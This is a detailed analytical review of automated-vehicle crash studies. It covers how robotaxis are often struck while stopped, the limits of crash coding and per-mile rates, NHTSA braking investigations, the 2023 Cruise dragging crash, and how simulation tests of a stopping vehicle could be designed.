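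Turning crashes show the same pattern. In Andriola and colleagues' sample, 89% of crashes during an automated vehicle's right turn and 83% of those during a left turn were rear-end collisions. In the human data, most were angle collisions (61% for right turns and 69% for left turns), in which the turning vehicle collides with one coming from another direction. A human driver who misjudges a gap typically turns into someone's path, while an automated vehicle tends to wait and get hit from behind.

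Single-vehicle crashes made up 6.6% of the automated sample and 28.7% of the human one. Most of the human drivers in these crashes ran off the road. The automated vehicles more often hit the kerb or something lying in the road, such as debris or a fallen power cable.

### Two ways of writing down a crash

Some of the differences between the two sets could come from the coding. For the automated vehicles, the researchers coded every event mentioned in each company's narrative. The federal sample already has coded events, with three fields for each vehicle before the collision: its movement, the critical event, and any attempt to avoid the crash. Andriola and colleagues joined these fields to the collision events, which gave 123 types of event, compared with 52 for the automated vehicles. The most common sequence for running into a stopped car has seven events in the human data, while the automated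 equivalent, S1-X21, has two.

The federal format has only one field for a vehicle's movement, so it cannot show that a driver stopped, set off and stopped again. Stopping and slowing do not appear in the human turning crashes, which Andriola and colleagues take as a sign that human drivers hesitate less. They may be right, but if a human driver did hesitate, these fields would show little of it.

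The coding also affects their first observable result, that clusters of pedestrian and cyclist crashes appear only in the human data. They suggest that automated vehicles may be more careful around pedestrians and cyclists, or better at seeing them. But the federal data have separate codes for hitting a pedestrian and a cyclist, whereas the 2021 labels refer to a "second road user" of any kind, and none of the labels added since names either group. The automated sample contains 18 pedestrian or cyclist crashes, more than the 11 in the narrow-street cluster, so they might also have formed a cluster if they had had their own label.

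### Shares and rates

Even perfectly matched coding would not show which kind of vehicle is safer, as Andriola and colleagues acknowledge. The share of each crash type does not measure how often a vehicle crashes. If a vehicle avoids some rear-end crashes but most crashes of other types, rear-end crashes will make up a larger share of those that remain.

This seems to have happened with Waymo. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for IIHS, found that Waymo's driverless vehicles were in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. Other drivers also rear-ended them less often, but only by 40%, so these crashes would make up almost twice as large a share of Waymo's crashes as of human drivers' crashes (0.60 / 0.32 ≈ 1.9).

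*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found a gap between Waymo's and Cruise's crash rates within San Francisco, so the gap in the 2021 sample may not be due only to where they drove. In San Francisco, Waymo's driverless vehicles had a lower crash rate than the human benchmark, and Cruise's had a much higher one. Andriola and colleagues also compare the two companies, but their text and table are inconsistent about which company dominates some of the contexts.

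The two samples also differ because the human one contains only crashes reported to the police. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, IIHS researchers judged that only 22% of 736 automated-vehicle crashes were likely to be police-reportable. If the same share applies to the 555, more than 400 would be too minor for the human data. This could account for much of the difference in severity. None of the automated-vehicle crashes was fatal, compared with 0.6% of the human ones. The report gives two different injury shares for the automated vehicles, both well below the 36% for human drivers.

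Jang corrects for most of this by using a language model to sort the automated-vehicle narratives into the federal crash types, and by comparing only crashes that pass the same kind of severity test. Two differences remain under every definition tried. The share of crashes involving a turn across another vehicle's path is 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, and the share involving a single vehicle is 0.19 to 0.56 times as large. The smaller shares of left-turn and single-vehicle crashes that Andriola and colleagues found are therefore probably real. Jang's turning result is less certain than the single-vehicle result because it depends more on how accurately the model sorted the narratives.

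### Expectancy violations

People learn from experience what other road users are likely to do, and they can cope with a certain range of behaviour. An expectancy violation is behaviour outside that range or at its edge, which may lead someone else to respond wrongly. Andriola and colleagues reviewed the narratives for signs of expectancy violations and found them in two contexts, turns and crossing paths.

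In the turning crashes, they think the automated vehicle surprised the driver behind. In one narrative, a Waymo vehicle set off when the light turned green, then stopped to yield to oncoming traffic, and the car behind hit it at about 5 mph. In another, a Waymo vehicle was yielding to cross-traffic before turning right at a red light when a car hit its rear bumper at about 3 mph.

The first case is fairly convincing, because the vehicle set off and then stopped again, as in the 2021 Hesitation cluster. The second is weaker, because a human driver would also have had to wait for the cross-traffic, and the driver behind might have been watching that traffic instead of the car in front. Neither narrative records what the driver behind expected, and the company, which wrote both, may never have asked.

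In the crossing crashes, it was usually the human driver who acted unexpectedly. In one, an Audi rolled through a stop sign and struck an automated Lexus that had already begun to brake. In another crash, a Cruise vehicle entered an intersection on a green light and collided with a fire engine that had its emergency lights on. Andriola and colleagues count the automated vehicle as the one that acted unexpectedly in this case, because the fire crew expected others to give way.

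A driver who runs a red light is hard to anticipate whether a person or a computer is driving the other car, so these crashes reveal little about automated vehicles in particular. The paper still suggests that automated vehicles should anticipate such violations better. It reports that another vehicle ran a red light or stop sign in 2.2% of crashes for automated vehicles and 1.2% for human drivers. But its cluster table lists 21 crashes with the single sequence "go straight, other vehicle runs stop sign or red light, struck", which alone make up 3.8% of the sample. The human figure also comes from a separate field for traffic violations, so the figures for automated vehicles and human drivers are not directly comparable in any case.

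Li and colleagues used the Driving Reliability and Error Analysis Method (DREAM) to look for the causes of 15 of their crossing-path crashes. In DREAM, an analyst starts with an observable error, such as moving off too early, and works back through a fixed list of possible causes to build a chain. Li and colleagues applied it only to the human drivers, because the crash reports don't show how the automated system reached its decisions.

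In nine of the 15 crashes, the chain includes "habitually stretching rules": five drivers ran a stop sign and four ran a red light. The other main cause Li and colleagues identify is the expectation of certain behaviour. Ten of the 15 crashes happened at night, compared with about a third of the whole sample, and they suggest that drivers expected empty roads and so took chances. This is plausible, but a crash report can show only that a driver ran a light once, so the habit and the expectation are the analysts' inferences.

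For the rear-end crashes, Li and colleagues searched for association rules, which link a set of conditions to a type of crash. A rule's confidence is the share of crashes meeting the conditions that are of that type. Its lift is the confidence divided by the type's overall share, so a lift above 1 means the type is more common under those conditions. In the rule supported by the most crashes, the condition is that the automated vehicle was stopped at a signal on the approach to an intersection, and the crash type is "lead vehicle stopped". This rule has a confidence of 97% and a lift of 1.73, but it is almost true by definition.

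Other rules involve less obvious settings, such as ramps where the automated vehicle was waiting to merge. These could help a tester choose road layouts, but the evidence for them is weak. The published lifts imply that Li and colleagues calculated the rules on about 184 rear-end crashes, so the ramp rule is based on about seven crashes and some of the others on four. The algorithm also generated 342,153 candidate rules before filtering, so many that some will reach 100% confidence by chance.

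### Driver assistance and full automation

*A Comparison of Patterns and Contributing Factors of ADAS and ADS* (Yan, Huang and He, 2023) compares automated vehicles with cars that have driver assistance. The assistance systems in the study control both steering and speed, but the driver must pay attention throughout. The study began with 1,374 driver-assistance reports and 475 automated-vehicle reports that companies had filed with NHTSA by November 2022. After duplicates, reports with confidential narratives and reports with too little detail were removed, 92 driver-assistance reports and 110 automated-vehicle reports were left.

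They adapted the 2021 labels and sorted the 202 crashes into five clusters. In the largest, the vehicle stopped and another road user then hit it. This cluster includes 57 of the 110 automated-vehicle crashes (52%) but only 9 of the 92 driver-assistance crashes (10%). Cars with driver assistance hit objects more often (20 crashes, compared with 10 for automated vehicles). Ten driver-assistance crashes were labeled as involving a distracted driver or a wrong operation, but no automated-vehicle crashes were.

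Much of the difference in stopped vehicles could come from the reporting rules. Ding, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2023) explain in *Exploratory analysis of injury severity under different levels of driving automation* that companies had to report a driver-assistance crash only if it was serious, for example if someone died, an air bag went off or a vehicle needed a tow. For automated vehicles, any property damage was enough. A gentle knock from behind would therefore appear only in the automated-vehicle group. The sources of information also differ, since owners of ordinary cars supply many of the driver-assistance accounts, while automated-vehicle companies have their own fleets and sensor records.

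Yan and colleagues also used regression to relate the clusters to speed and injuries. Crashes at higher speeds were less likely to be in the stopping cluster. The odds of injury were about eight times as high when the other road user broke a traffic rule as when they made an ordinary manoeuvre, but the size of this effect is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 2 to 32). Only 48 of the 202 reports were complete, so Yan and colleagues used an algorithm to fill in the missing values.

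Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman (2025), in *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4*, use a much larger sample of 2,380 federal records up to July 2024. But they cluster the crashes by attributes such as time, weather and speed, not by the order of events. They also convert categories such as weather into numbers before measuring distances, so whether "clear" is closer to "rain" or to "fog" can depend on which number each category was assigned.

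### Changes over the years

Andriola and colleagues also looked at how the mix of automated-vehicle crashes changed up to 2023. The shares of right-turn and left-turn crashes fell in the later years, while the share of rear-end crashes with a slowing or stopped automated vehicle stayed roughly stable. The shares grew for crashes with objects, crashes on narrow streets, and crashes in which both vehicles were stopped before the rear one moved.

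The paper suggests that better software made turns less surprising to the drivers behind, and that more assertive driving may have led to more collisions with objects. It links the growth in crashes in which both vehicles were stopped to hostility, since many narratives describe people deliberately trying to damage or disable the automated vehicles.

There is little evidence yet for any of these explanations. When the share of turning crashes falls, the shares of other types must rise, even if those other types are no more frequent per mile. The data did not include federal reports until 2021, and the companies also moved into new streets and began driving without safety drivers. The 11 narrow-street crashes are also very few to infer a trend from. Li and colleagues found similar growth in collisions with objects and with cyclists and other non-motorized vehicles, which together made up more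 than 20% of the crashes in 2023. But they used many of the same California reports, so their finding is not independent confirmation.

The later crashes also outgrew the 2021 labels. Andriola and colleagues had to add eight events:

- the automated vehicle passes another on the left;
- it passes another on the right;
- it hits a third vehicle;
- it hits a parked vehicle;
- it goes straight;
- it or another vehicle changes lanes;
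- it or another vehicle leaves the roadway;
- it or another vehicle strays into the opposite lane.

The automated vehicle can be the one acting in all eight of these events. The additions also change the results considerably. In eight of the 13 clusters, the most common sequence contains at least one of the added events, and in seven of those clusters the sequence begins with "goes straight". Yan and colleagues applied the older label A1, "accelerate/proceed", to a car travelling at 66 mph on a highway. A tester given the sequence A1-X21 would not know whether the vehicle should start from a standstill or at full speed.

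## Crashes in which the automated vehicle had already stopped

Researchers using different labels and different reports keep finding a large group of crashes in which the automated vehicle had stopped. NHTSA analysts looked for them in the federal reports, and *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) presents the results for 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 in which the automated system was engaged at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. Analysts recorded the type of each crash, what the automated vehicle was doing, and whether it had a safety driver. The figures below are for the 1,437 crashes that involved light vehicles.

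The automated vehicle was stopped in about 60% of the crashes in which the system was still engaged at impact (63% for vehicles without a safety driver and 58% for those with one). The share was only 23% when a safety driver had deliberately taken over, probably because people have less reason to take over from a stopped vehicle.

Rear-end collisions were the most common type, with 446 crashes, and in 97% of them the other vehicle ran into the automated one. With the system engaged, other vehicles hit the automated vehicle from behind 412 times, and it hit the vehicle in front six times. The automated vehicle was stopped in about three quarters of the 412 crashes. In the rest, it was slowing down or moving steadily at a lower speed than the vehicle behind.

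Wiacek also reports why these vehicles had stopped or slowed. Of the driverless vehicles, 39% were responding to a red light, 19% to a traffic jam and 13% to a stop sign. Another 10% were yielding to police or to crossing or oncoming traffic, 9% were slowing for another vehicle or a pedestrian, and 11% had stopped or slowed for other reasons. Vehicles with a safety driver were more often yielding (24%) or slowing for another vehicle or a pedestrian (19%), and less often in a jam or at a stop sign (12% combined).

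California's reports cover a longer period. Alam, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots*, used the language model GPT-5.4 Thinking to read 970 of them, dated from October 2014 to March 2026. They gave the model 25 questions about each report and told it to answer "NA" if it was less than 50% confident. They then used fixed rules to turn the answers into scenario types. The most common type, a rear-end crash with the automated vehicle stopped, accounted for 266 reports (27%). Across all crash types, the automated vehicle was stopped in 472 reports (49%).

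Alam and colleagues divide the 472 crashes into 269 rear-end crashes, 108 stops at intersections, 67 traffic stops, 23 stops because of an obstruction or uncertainty, and five others. Some of these categories describe how the vehicles collided and others describe why the vehicle had stopped. A vehicle hit from behind at a red light could fit any of the first three, so the figure of 23 doesn't reliably show how often a vehicle stopped because its software was unsure what to do.

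Alam and colleagues' own checks also give reason for caution about the details. The fields describing the vehicles' movements were inconsistent in 686 reports (71%). They attribute three quarters of these cases to conflicts within the report or errors in processing the model's answers. They have not yet compared the results with independent coding by people. The totals are believable mainly because analysts who read federal reports themselves get similar totals.

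The records lack much of what a tester would want to know. The other party's speed was unavailable in 88% of the reports and its lane in 78%. The automated vehicle's own speed and lane were each unavailable in about 76%. Some of these gaps may come from the model failing to read a difficult form, but most of them probably reflect what companies wrote. Automated vehicles measure their own speed continuously, so companies would usually have known the speeds missing from these records.

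### Why the published shares differ

The shares in the table run from about a quarter to about 60%, mainly because they count different types of crash.

| Source | Reports | Crashes counted | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiacek | Federal, 2021 to mid-2025, system engaged at impact | Rear-end only | 23% (calculated) |
| Alam and colleagues | California, 2014 to March 2026 | Rear-end only | 27% |
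| Alam and colleagues | California, 2014 to March 2026 | All types | 49% |
| *Rise of the machines* | Federal, 2021 to 2024 | All types | 58% |
| Wiacek | Federal, 2021 to mid-2025, system engaged at impact | All types | About 60% |

The two rear-end figures are close, although they come from different reporting systems and coding methods. The difference grows when the count includes vehicles that another vehicle sideswiped or reversed into. Of the 1,033 driverless crashes in the NHTSA analysis, about 650 involved a stopped vehicle. Only about 200 of those were rear-end collisions, while about 185 were sideswipes by a vehicle going the same way and up to 163 were collisions with a reversing vehicle.

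The meaning of "stopped" also varies, since it can describe either what the vehicle was doing before the crash or its speed at impact. A vehicle that brakes to a halt half a second before the collision has zero speed at impact, but an analyst could reasonably record its earlier movement as slowing. Conversely, the 40% in the 2021 study includes vehicles that had stopped and then moved off again. Even analysts of the same federal data use different terms. Wiacek's chart gives speed "at impact", while the IIHS study gives "pre-crash speed".

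The share of kerbside crashes in a dataset depends partly on the period it covers. Crashes without a safety driver rose from 5% of the light-vehicle crashes in 2021 to 89% in the first half of 2025, as robotaxi services grew. Robotaxis stop at the kerb to let people in and out, which test vehicles with safety drivers rarely do. The California form also covered only vehicles on test permits, so Alam and colleagues' data would contain fewer of these kerbside crashes. They kept all 970 reports, including those in which a person was driving, which probably lowers the share of kerbside crashes further.

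### Where the vehicles had stopped

The simplest case is an automated vehicle waiting in a queue. It can stop normally at a red light or in a jam and still be hit because the driver behind fails to stop. In the NHTSA analysis, 71% of the driverless vehicles that another driver hit from behind were at a red light, in a jam or at a stop sign.

A vehicle that stops partway through a turn is easier for the driver behind to misread, as in the Hesitation crashes of the 2021 study. The yielding category in the NHTSA analysis probably contains many of these crashes, but it does not separate them from crashes in which the vehicle had pulled over for police.

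Automated vehicles stopped at the kerb usually collide with a vehicle passing alongside. Among the driverless vehicles in same-direction sideswipes, 43% were stopped, 24% were picking up a passenger and 10% were parked. Among those with a safety driver, 24% were stopped and none were parked or picking up a passenger. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, quotes two reports in which the passing vehicle hit an open rear door on the driver's side. In one, a rider opened the door to get out as an SUV went by. In the other, the automated vehicle was waiting with its hazard lights on, and a passenger opened the door into the next lane to get in.

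The driving system did not open either door, but it chose to stop where the door on the traffic side was usable. A sequence such as "stops, other vehicle passes, struck" would leave out the passenger's action, which turned a normal pass into a crash.

Another driver reversed into the automated vehicle in 191 crashes, or 13% of the light-vehicle total. In one case that Espeland quotes, the vehicle had stopped in a parking lot to collect a rider, and a car backed out of a space into its side. In another, the automated vehicle stopped for a car that was backing up, and the safety driver took over and reversed to get out of the way, but the car kept coming and hit the front of the vehicle. Both crashes have the same crash type, but the second is quite different because it involves a disengagement and an attempt to escape.

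In the remaining kind of crash, which Andriola and colleagues separated out, both vehicles have stopped and the rear one then rolls forward. Neither Alam and colleagues nor the NHTSA team distinguish these crashes from those in which the driver behind arrives at speed. The driver who rolls forward had braked successfully but moved too early, whereas the driver who arrives at speed failed to brake.

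Most of these crashes are minor. The IIHS researchers judged that 14% of the crashes with a stopped automated vehicle were serious enough, or possibly serious enough, for a reasonable person to report to the police. The figure was about 25% when the vehicle was moving at up to 10 mph and 43% at 11 to 44 mph. The automated vehicle was stopped in 61 (38%) of the 159 crashes that met this standard, compared with 58% of all crashes. The researchers considered 20% of rear-end crashes reportable, compared with 11% of same-direction sideswipes and 7% of reversing crashes.

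Tows are a misleading measure of crash severity. When Jang counted any crash with a tow as serious, reversing crashes made up about ten times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. But all those driverless reversing crashes counted as serious only because a company towed its own vehicle. Fleet operators often tow a vehicle that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight.

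### Do automated vehicles stop for longer, or in worse places?

Someone has to make a mistake for a vehicle to hit a stationary one, but that does not explain why automated vehicles are so often the stationary one. They may spend more time standing still because they work in busy cities. Other drivers may be making the same errors that they make behind human drivers. Or the automated vehicles may stop when or where other people do not expect it.

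The first possibility is easy to underestimate because researchers usually divide crashes by miles. A stationary vehicle covers no miles, so the rate depends on two things:

hits while stopped per mile = hits per stationary hour × stationary hours per mile

Suppose a robotaxi spends twice as long stopped per mile as the average car. Other vehicles would then hit it twice as often per mile while it was stopped, even if drivers treated it like any other car.

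*Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021) is the most direct attempt to find out whether the stops themselves are a problem. Goodall used California crash reports up to March 2020 and the companies' mileages. The data on human drivers came from a study that recorded more than 3,500 people in their own cars between 2012 and 2014. Because the recorders captured crashes that nobody reported to the police, the comparison could include minor collisions on both sides. Goodall also weighted the drivers by age to match the US driving population.

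Other vehicles rear-ended automated vehicles 17.2 times per million miles, compared with 3.6 times for human drivers. Much of this gap may come from where the vehicles drove. The human rate was 7.6 in business and industrial areas but only 0.6 in moderately dense residential areas. Waymo, which tested mostly in suburban Mountain View, had a rate of 10.4, and its confidence interval overlapped the human one for business areas. Cruise's rate in central San Francisco was 43.6.

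Goodall then separated vehicles that were stopped from those that were moving:

| Struck from behind, per million miles | Automated vehicles | Human drivers, business and industrial areas | Human drivers, all roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| While stopped | 8.9 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| While moving | 8.4 | 6.5 | 3.0 |

In business areas, automated vehicles' crash rate while moving was close to that of human-driven vehicles, but their rate while stopped was about five times as high. Goodall reasons that if sudden braking were the main problem, the excess should appear among moving vehicles. It appears among stopped ones, so the timing and location of the stops are more plausible causes.

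This is a sensible inference, but there are at least two reasons to doubt it. First, the rates are per mile, so they do not account for time spent stationary. A test vehicle on a street with a traffic light on every block might stop far more often than a volunteer's car in an area with some businesses. Second, a vehicle can brake sharply, stop completely and get hit a moment later. That crash would count as "stopped" even if the braking caused it.

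The figures for human-driven cars are also hard to reconcile. In Goodall's data, only about 18% of the human-driven cars hit from behind were stopped. In Jang's sample of police-reported crashes, 65% were stationary at impact, which is higher than the 52% for driverless vehicles.

Severity may explain part of the difference between 18% and 65%, because Jang's human-driver crashes were all serious enough for a police report. The analysts who watched the recordings may also have classified a car by what it was doing when the trouble began, which could explain some of the difference. The recordings could also be missing very light contacts, because the equipment identified crashes from the car's movements or when the driver pressed a button, whereas companies had to report even the gentlest tap that caused damage. Whatever the reason, the evidence that automated vehicles are unusually vulnerable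 while stopped depends heavily on which human drivers they are compared with.

### More recent rates

Goodall's figures describe test vehicles from before robotaxi services expanded. In two-vehicle crashes in the newer IIHS comparison, other drivers rear-ended driverless Waymo vehicles 0.26 times per million miles and human-driven cars 0.43 times. This 40% reduction is based on 13 Waymo crashes, and the confidence interval for the ratio, 0.35 to 1.03, just includes 1, which would mean no difference. Waymo vehicles rear-ended other vehicles at a 91% lower rate than human drivers did, but this is based on only two crashes.

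The IIHS study counts only crashes that someone might have reported to the police, whereas Goodall counted all crashes. The difference between the rate of 0.26 and Goodall's 10.4 therefore does not mean that Waymo's vehicles improved fortyfold.

Waymo publishes injury-crash figures by type for a much greater distance, 220.6 million driverless miles up to March 2026. It compares them with the number of crashes expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo had 73 front-to-rear injury crashes, 48% fewer than the 139 expected. The reduction was 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections (13 against 340) and 97% for single-vehicle crashes (2 against 60). Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but about a sixth of those expected for human drivers.

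The 48% reduction covers both crashes in which the Waymo ran into someone and crashes in which someone ran into the Waymo. A rough calculation can separate the two. Every rear-end crash between two human drivers has one car in front and one behind, so human drivers would be the ones hit in about half of the 139 crashes, or 70. Jang's and Wiacek's figures suggest that Waymo's vehicles were the ones hit in 89% to 98% of their 73 crashes, which would be 65 to 71 crashes. Almost the whole reduction could therefore come from Waymo's vehicles rarely running into others, with little or no reduction in how often others injure someone by running into a Waymo.

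These counts may also make Waymo look safer than it is. About half of the driverless Waymos in the crashes that IIHS judged reportable had nobody on board who could be injured. Waymo could therefore have more collisions than human drivers but the same number of injury crashes. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which its vehicle was waiting in a legal parking space, because police data treat parked cars as fixed objects. That is a reasonable way to match the human data, but it removes some of the kerbside crashes from the comparison.

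### Errors by other drivers and choices about stopping

Nearly every account of these crashes puts the responsibility on the other driver. Alam and colleagues' model assigned the blame to the other road user in 83% of the 970 reports and to the automated vehicle in 14%, but the companies had written the reports. Jang tested how far such accounts influence a language model by comparing its answers with the recorded points of contact. In 26 crashes, the points of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had hit the other one. The model gave that answer in only seven of them, even though it was instructed to go by the geometry of the contact and ignore fault.

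The conclusion is still probably right for most vehicles in queues. A driver who runs into a car at a red light has made an error, whoever wrote the report. Drivers make the same error behind human-driven cars, and the recent Waymo figures don't clearly show that they make it more often behind automated vehicles. Ordinary mistakes and a lot of time in city traffic seem enough to explain these crashes.

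The evidence of poorly chosen stops is stronger for crashes outside the queue. For each type of crash, Jang compared how often driverless and human-driven vehicles in the same position were stationary at impact.

| Type of crash | Driverless vehicles stationary | Human-driven vehicles stationary |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 52% | 65% |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 65% | 6% |
| One vehicle turns into the other's path | 42% | 5% |
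| Both going straight on crossing roads | 20% | 0.4% |

In the last three types, the driverless vehicle was far more likely to be stationary. Some of these vehicles may have correctly stopped because they detected the danger, while others may already have been stopped where crossing or passing traffic had trouble getting around them. The shares do not distinguish between these two cases.

The gap for sideswipes is probably also overstated. A person who stops at the kerb and turns off the engine has parked, so police data would not count that car as a vehicle in traffic, but a robotaxi waiting in the same spot may count as a stopped vehicle in the federal reports. Taxis and delivery vans would be a fairer comparison than the average car, because their drivers also stop at the kerb often.

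Among automated vehicles hit from behind, 43% of those with a safety driver were yielding or slowing for someone, compared with 19% of the driverless ones. This could mean that newer software hesitates less. It could also reflect different cities, or companies putting safety drivers in vehicles that are new to an area. Goodall notes that many automated vehicles were turning right when another vehicle ran into them, but that the human data had no matching figures for right turns on red or for stop signs. Those figures, along with the hours vehicles spend stationary, would help settle the question more than another large collection of crash reports would.

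### Investigations into unexpected braking

Some vehicles recorded as stopped may have braked hard just before. NHTSA opened an investigation into Cruise in December 2022 after three crashes in which a Cruise vehicle braked and a road user approaching quickly from behind ran into it. NHTSA closed the investigation in August 2024, after Cruise recalled nearly 1,200 vehicles over unexpected braking.

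Goodall's combined rates obscure an early sign of this problem. Only 30% of the Cruise vehicles hit from behind were stopped, compared with 79% of the Waymo vehicles. Applying these percentages to the companies' overall rates gives about 30 hits per million miles for moving Cruise vehicles and about 2 for moving Waymo vehicles. The rate for moving human-driven vehicles in urban areas was 6.9, with an upper confidence limit of about 18. So Goodall's conclusion that braking was not the main problem fits Waymo much better than Cruise. San Francisco's traffic could explain some of Cruise's excess, but probably not all of it.

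In May 2024, NHTSA opened a similar investigation into Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Two of its test vehicles, both modified Toyota Highlanders, had braked suddenly, and a motorcyclist had run into the back of each. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in 2025 to correct the software, and NHTSA then closed the case.

A motorcyclist who runs into a braking car risks much worse injury than a driver who runs into one in a queue, but both crashes could have the same crash sequence, "automated vehicle stops, struck".

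### When the first collision is not the last

The IIHS researchers found no fatal crashes among the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into several vehicles waiting at a red light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the other cars. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian during a right turn. A second vehicle then hit the motorcyclist, who died.

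Stopping was not a mistake in either fatal crash. The Waymo in San Francisco was waiting at a red light like the cars around it, and the law requires drivers to stop for pedestrians. But the Tempe crash shows a weakness in the method, because a sequence that ends at the first collision would leave out the second impact and contain the same events as a minor collision in traffic.

The best-known example of this weakness is the Cruise crash of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco. A human driver hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise vehicle in the next lane. The Cruise vehicle braked, hit her and stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. *Rise of the machines* notes that the dragging probably injured her further.

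Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month. According to its recall filing, the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the vehicle tried to pull out of traffic instead of staying where it was. Pulling over is often a good idea after a minor side impact, but it was very dangerous here because a person was under the vehicle.

Under the rules Song and colleagues used, the sequence for this crash would be something like "other road user hits pedestrian, automated vehicle brakes, automated vehicle hits pedestrian". This could make a useful test of how quickly the vehicle reacts to someone thrown into its path. A vehicle could pass it, or do as well as anyone could expect, and still have the fault that led to the recall. To find that fault, the test would have to continue after the impact, with the pedestrian still in contact with the vehicle, and check that the vehicle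 stays still.

The existing notation could describe most of these later events if an analyst kept coding after the collision and added a label for what happened to the pedestrian. Getting an honest account of the events is harder. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission. Anyone coding those reports would have ended the sequence at the first impact.

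## How to test a vehicle that is struck while stopped

A test built from "stops, struck" has to begin well before the first impact, whereas one built from the Cruise dragging crash would have to continue after it. Suppose a simulation opens with the automated vehicle standing at a red light and a car approaching from behind. The automated vehicle can turn on its hazard lights, or creep forward if it has left room in front, but otherwise it can only wait. It passes the test if the simulated driver brakes in time and fails if not. The same software could therefore pass or fail depending on how the tester has set up the other driver.

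If the simulation starts ten or fifteen seconds earlier, with the automated vehicle still moving, its software makes most of the choices that matter. The tester can then score four things besides the collision:

- **Need.** The tester wrote the scenario, so they know whether it contains a reason to stop. Braking for a shadow or a parked car is an error even if nobody is behind.
- **Place.** The vehicle may stop at the line, or partway through a turn where the driver behind expects it to keep going.
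- **Braking.** A vehicle travelling at speed v that has a distance d in which to stop needs a steady deceleration of at least v²/(2d). At 10 m/s with 20 metres available, that is 2.5 m/s². A vehicle that brakes at 5 m/s² has used twice what it needed.
- **Hesitation.** The tester can count how often the vehicle sets off and stops again, and how far it moves in between.

Researchers don't agree on what counts as hard braking, so it is better to compare the braking with what the situation required than with a fixed limit. *Preventing Crashes in Mixed Traffic with Automated and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Sharma, Talebpour and colleagues, 2020) cites 2 m/s² as comfortable braking and about 2.9 m/s² as emergency braking, but it also cites an American highway design standard that treats 3.4 m/s² as comfortable.

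A vehicle could get a perfect braking score by never braking hard, even when a child runs into the road. The tester therefore also has to run scenarios in which a hard stop is the right response. A vehicle should not lose marks for a necessary stop, even if the car behind was following too closely.

### A worked example

Two cars are travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h), 10 metres apart. The automated vehicle in front brakes to a halt. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s².

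During the reaction time the following car covers 15 metres. It needs another 10 metres to stop (10² / (2 × 5)), so it travels 25 metres in all. It has the 10-metre gap plus whatever distance the front car covers while braking. The cars stop without touching if

gap + v² / (2 × front car's deceleration) ≥ v × reaction time + v² / (2 × following car's deceleration)

With these numbers, the front car must take at least 15 metres to stop, so it can brake at no more than about 3.3 m/s².

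| Front car's deceleration | Its stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 25 m | No contact; the cars come within 6.3 m |
| 3 m/s² | 16.7 m | No contact; the cars come within 1.7 m |
| 4 m/s² | 12.5 m | Struck at 18 km/h |
| 6 m/s² | 8.3 m | Struck at 29 km/h |

(When the front car brakes gently, the two cars can be closest while both are still moving, so a simulator has to check the gap at every step and not only at the end.)

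The following driver, the gap and the driver's reactions are the same in all four rows, so only the front car's braking determines whether there is a crash and how bad it is. In every crash, the front car has stopped by the time of impact, at most about half a second earlier. An analyst would therefore code each one as S1-X21, the same code as for a crash at a red light.

Whether the front car is hit depends just as much on the follower. If the following driver reacts in 1 second, the front car can brake at up to 5 m/s² without being hit. If the driver is looking at a phone and takes 2.5 seconds, the limit falls to just under 2 m/s². With a 20-metre gap and a 1-second reaction time, the follower could stop in time even if the front car braked at 8 m/s². One of the studies that Sharma and colleagues review gives this rate as a conservative estimate of what all vehicles can achieve.

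A single simulated follower gives a nearly arbitrary result. The tester would learn more by running each stop in front of many followers, with different gaps and reaction times, and reporting the share that collide. The tester could then put a human-driven car in front of the same followers. If 6% of them hit the automated vehicle and 2% hit the human-driven car, the difference comes from how the two vehicles stopped.

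### Why a recording can't stand in for the driver behind

A test can replay the following car's motion from sensor recordings of a real crash, but this works only as long as the tested vehicle does exactly what the original one did.

Suppose the recording comes from the third row of the table, where the front car braked at 4 m/s² and the other car hit it at 18 km/h. New software detects the hazard sooner and starts braking half a second earlier, just as hard. A real driver would also see the brake lights half a second earlier, and the crash would be the same. But the replayed car follows its original timing, so it hits the front car at a closing speed of about 28 km/h. The replay makes the crash look worse only because the recorded driver can't react to the earlier brake lights. The opposite error is also possible. If the new software doesn't stop at all, the replayed car still brakes, even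 though the vehicle ahead is driving away.

The alternative is a model that responds to the vehicle in front. A common one is the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets the follower's acceleration at each moment:

dv/dt = a [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the follower's speed, v₀ its desired speed, s the gap to the vehicle in front, and Δv the closing speed. The desired gap, s\*, is the sum of a standstill distance s₀, a time gap T multiplied by the speed, and a third term that grows when the follower is closing in. The constants a and b are the follower's maximum acceleration and comfortable deceleration. When the actual gap is smaller than the desired one, the follower brakes.

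In this basic form, the modeled driver reacts instantly and never looks away from the road, so the model is a poor choice for studying crashes caused by late reactions. A vehicle could repeatedly brake for no reason in front of such a follower and never be hit. The tester has to add a reaction delay, a chance of inattention, and a response to brake lights, which a driver can see before the gap has visibly shrunk.

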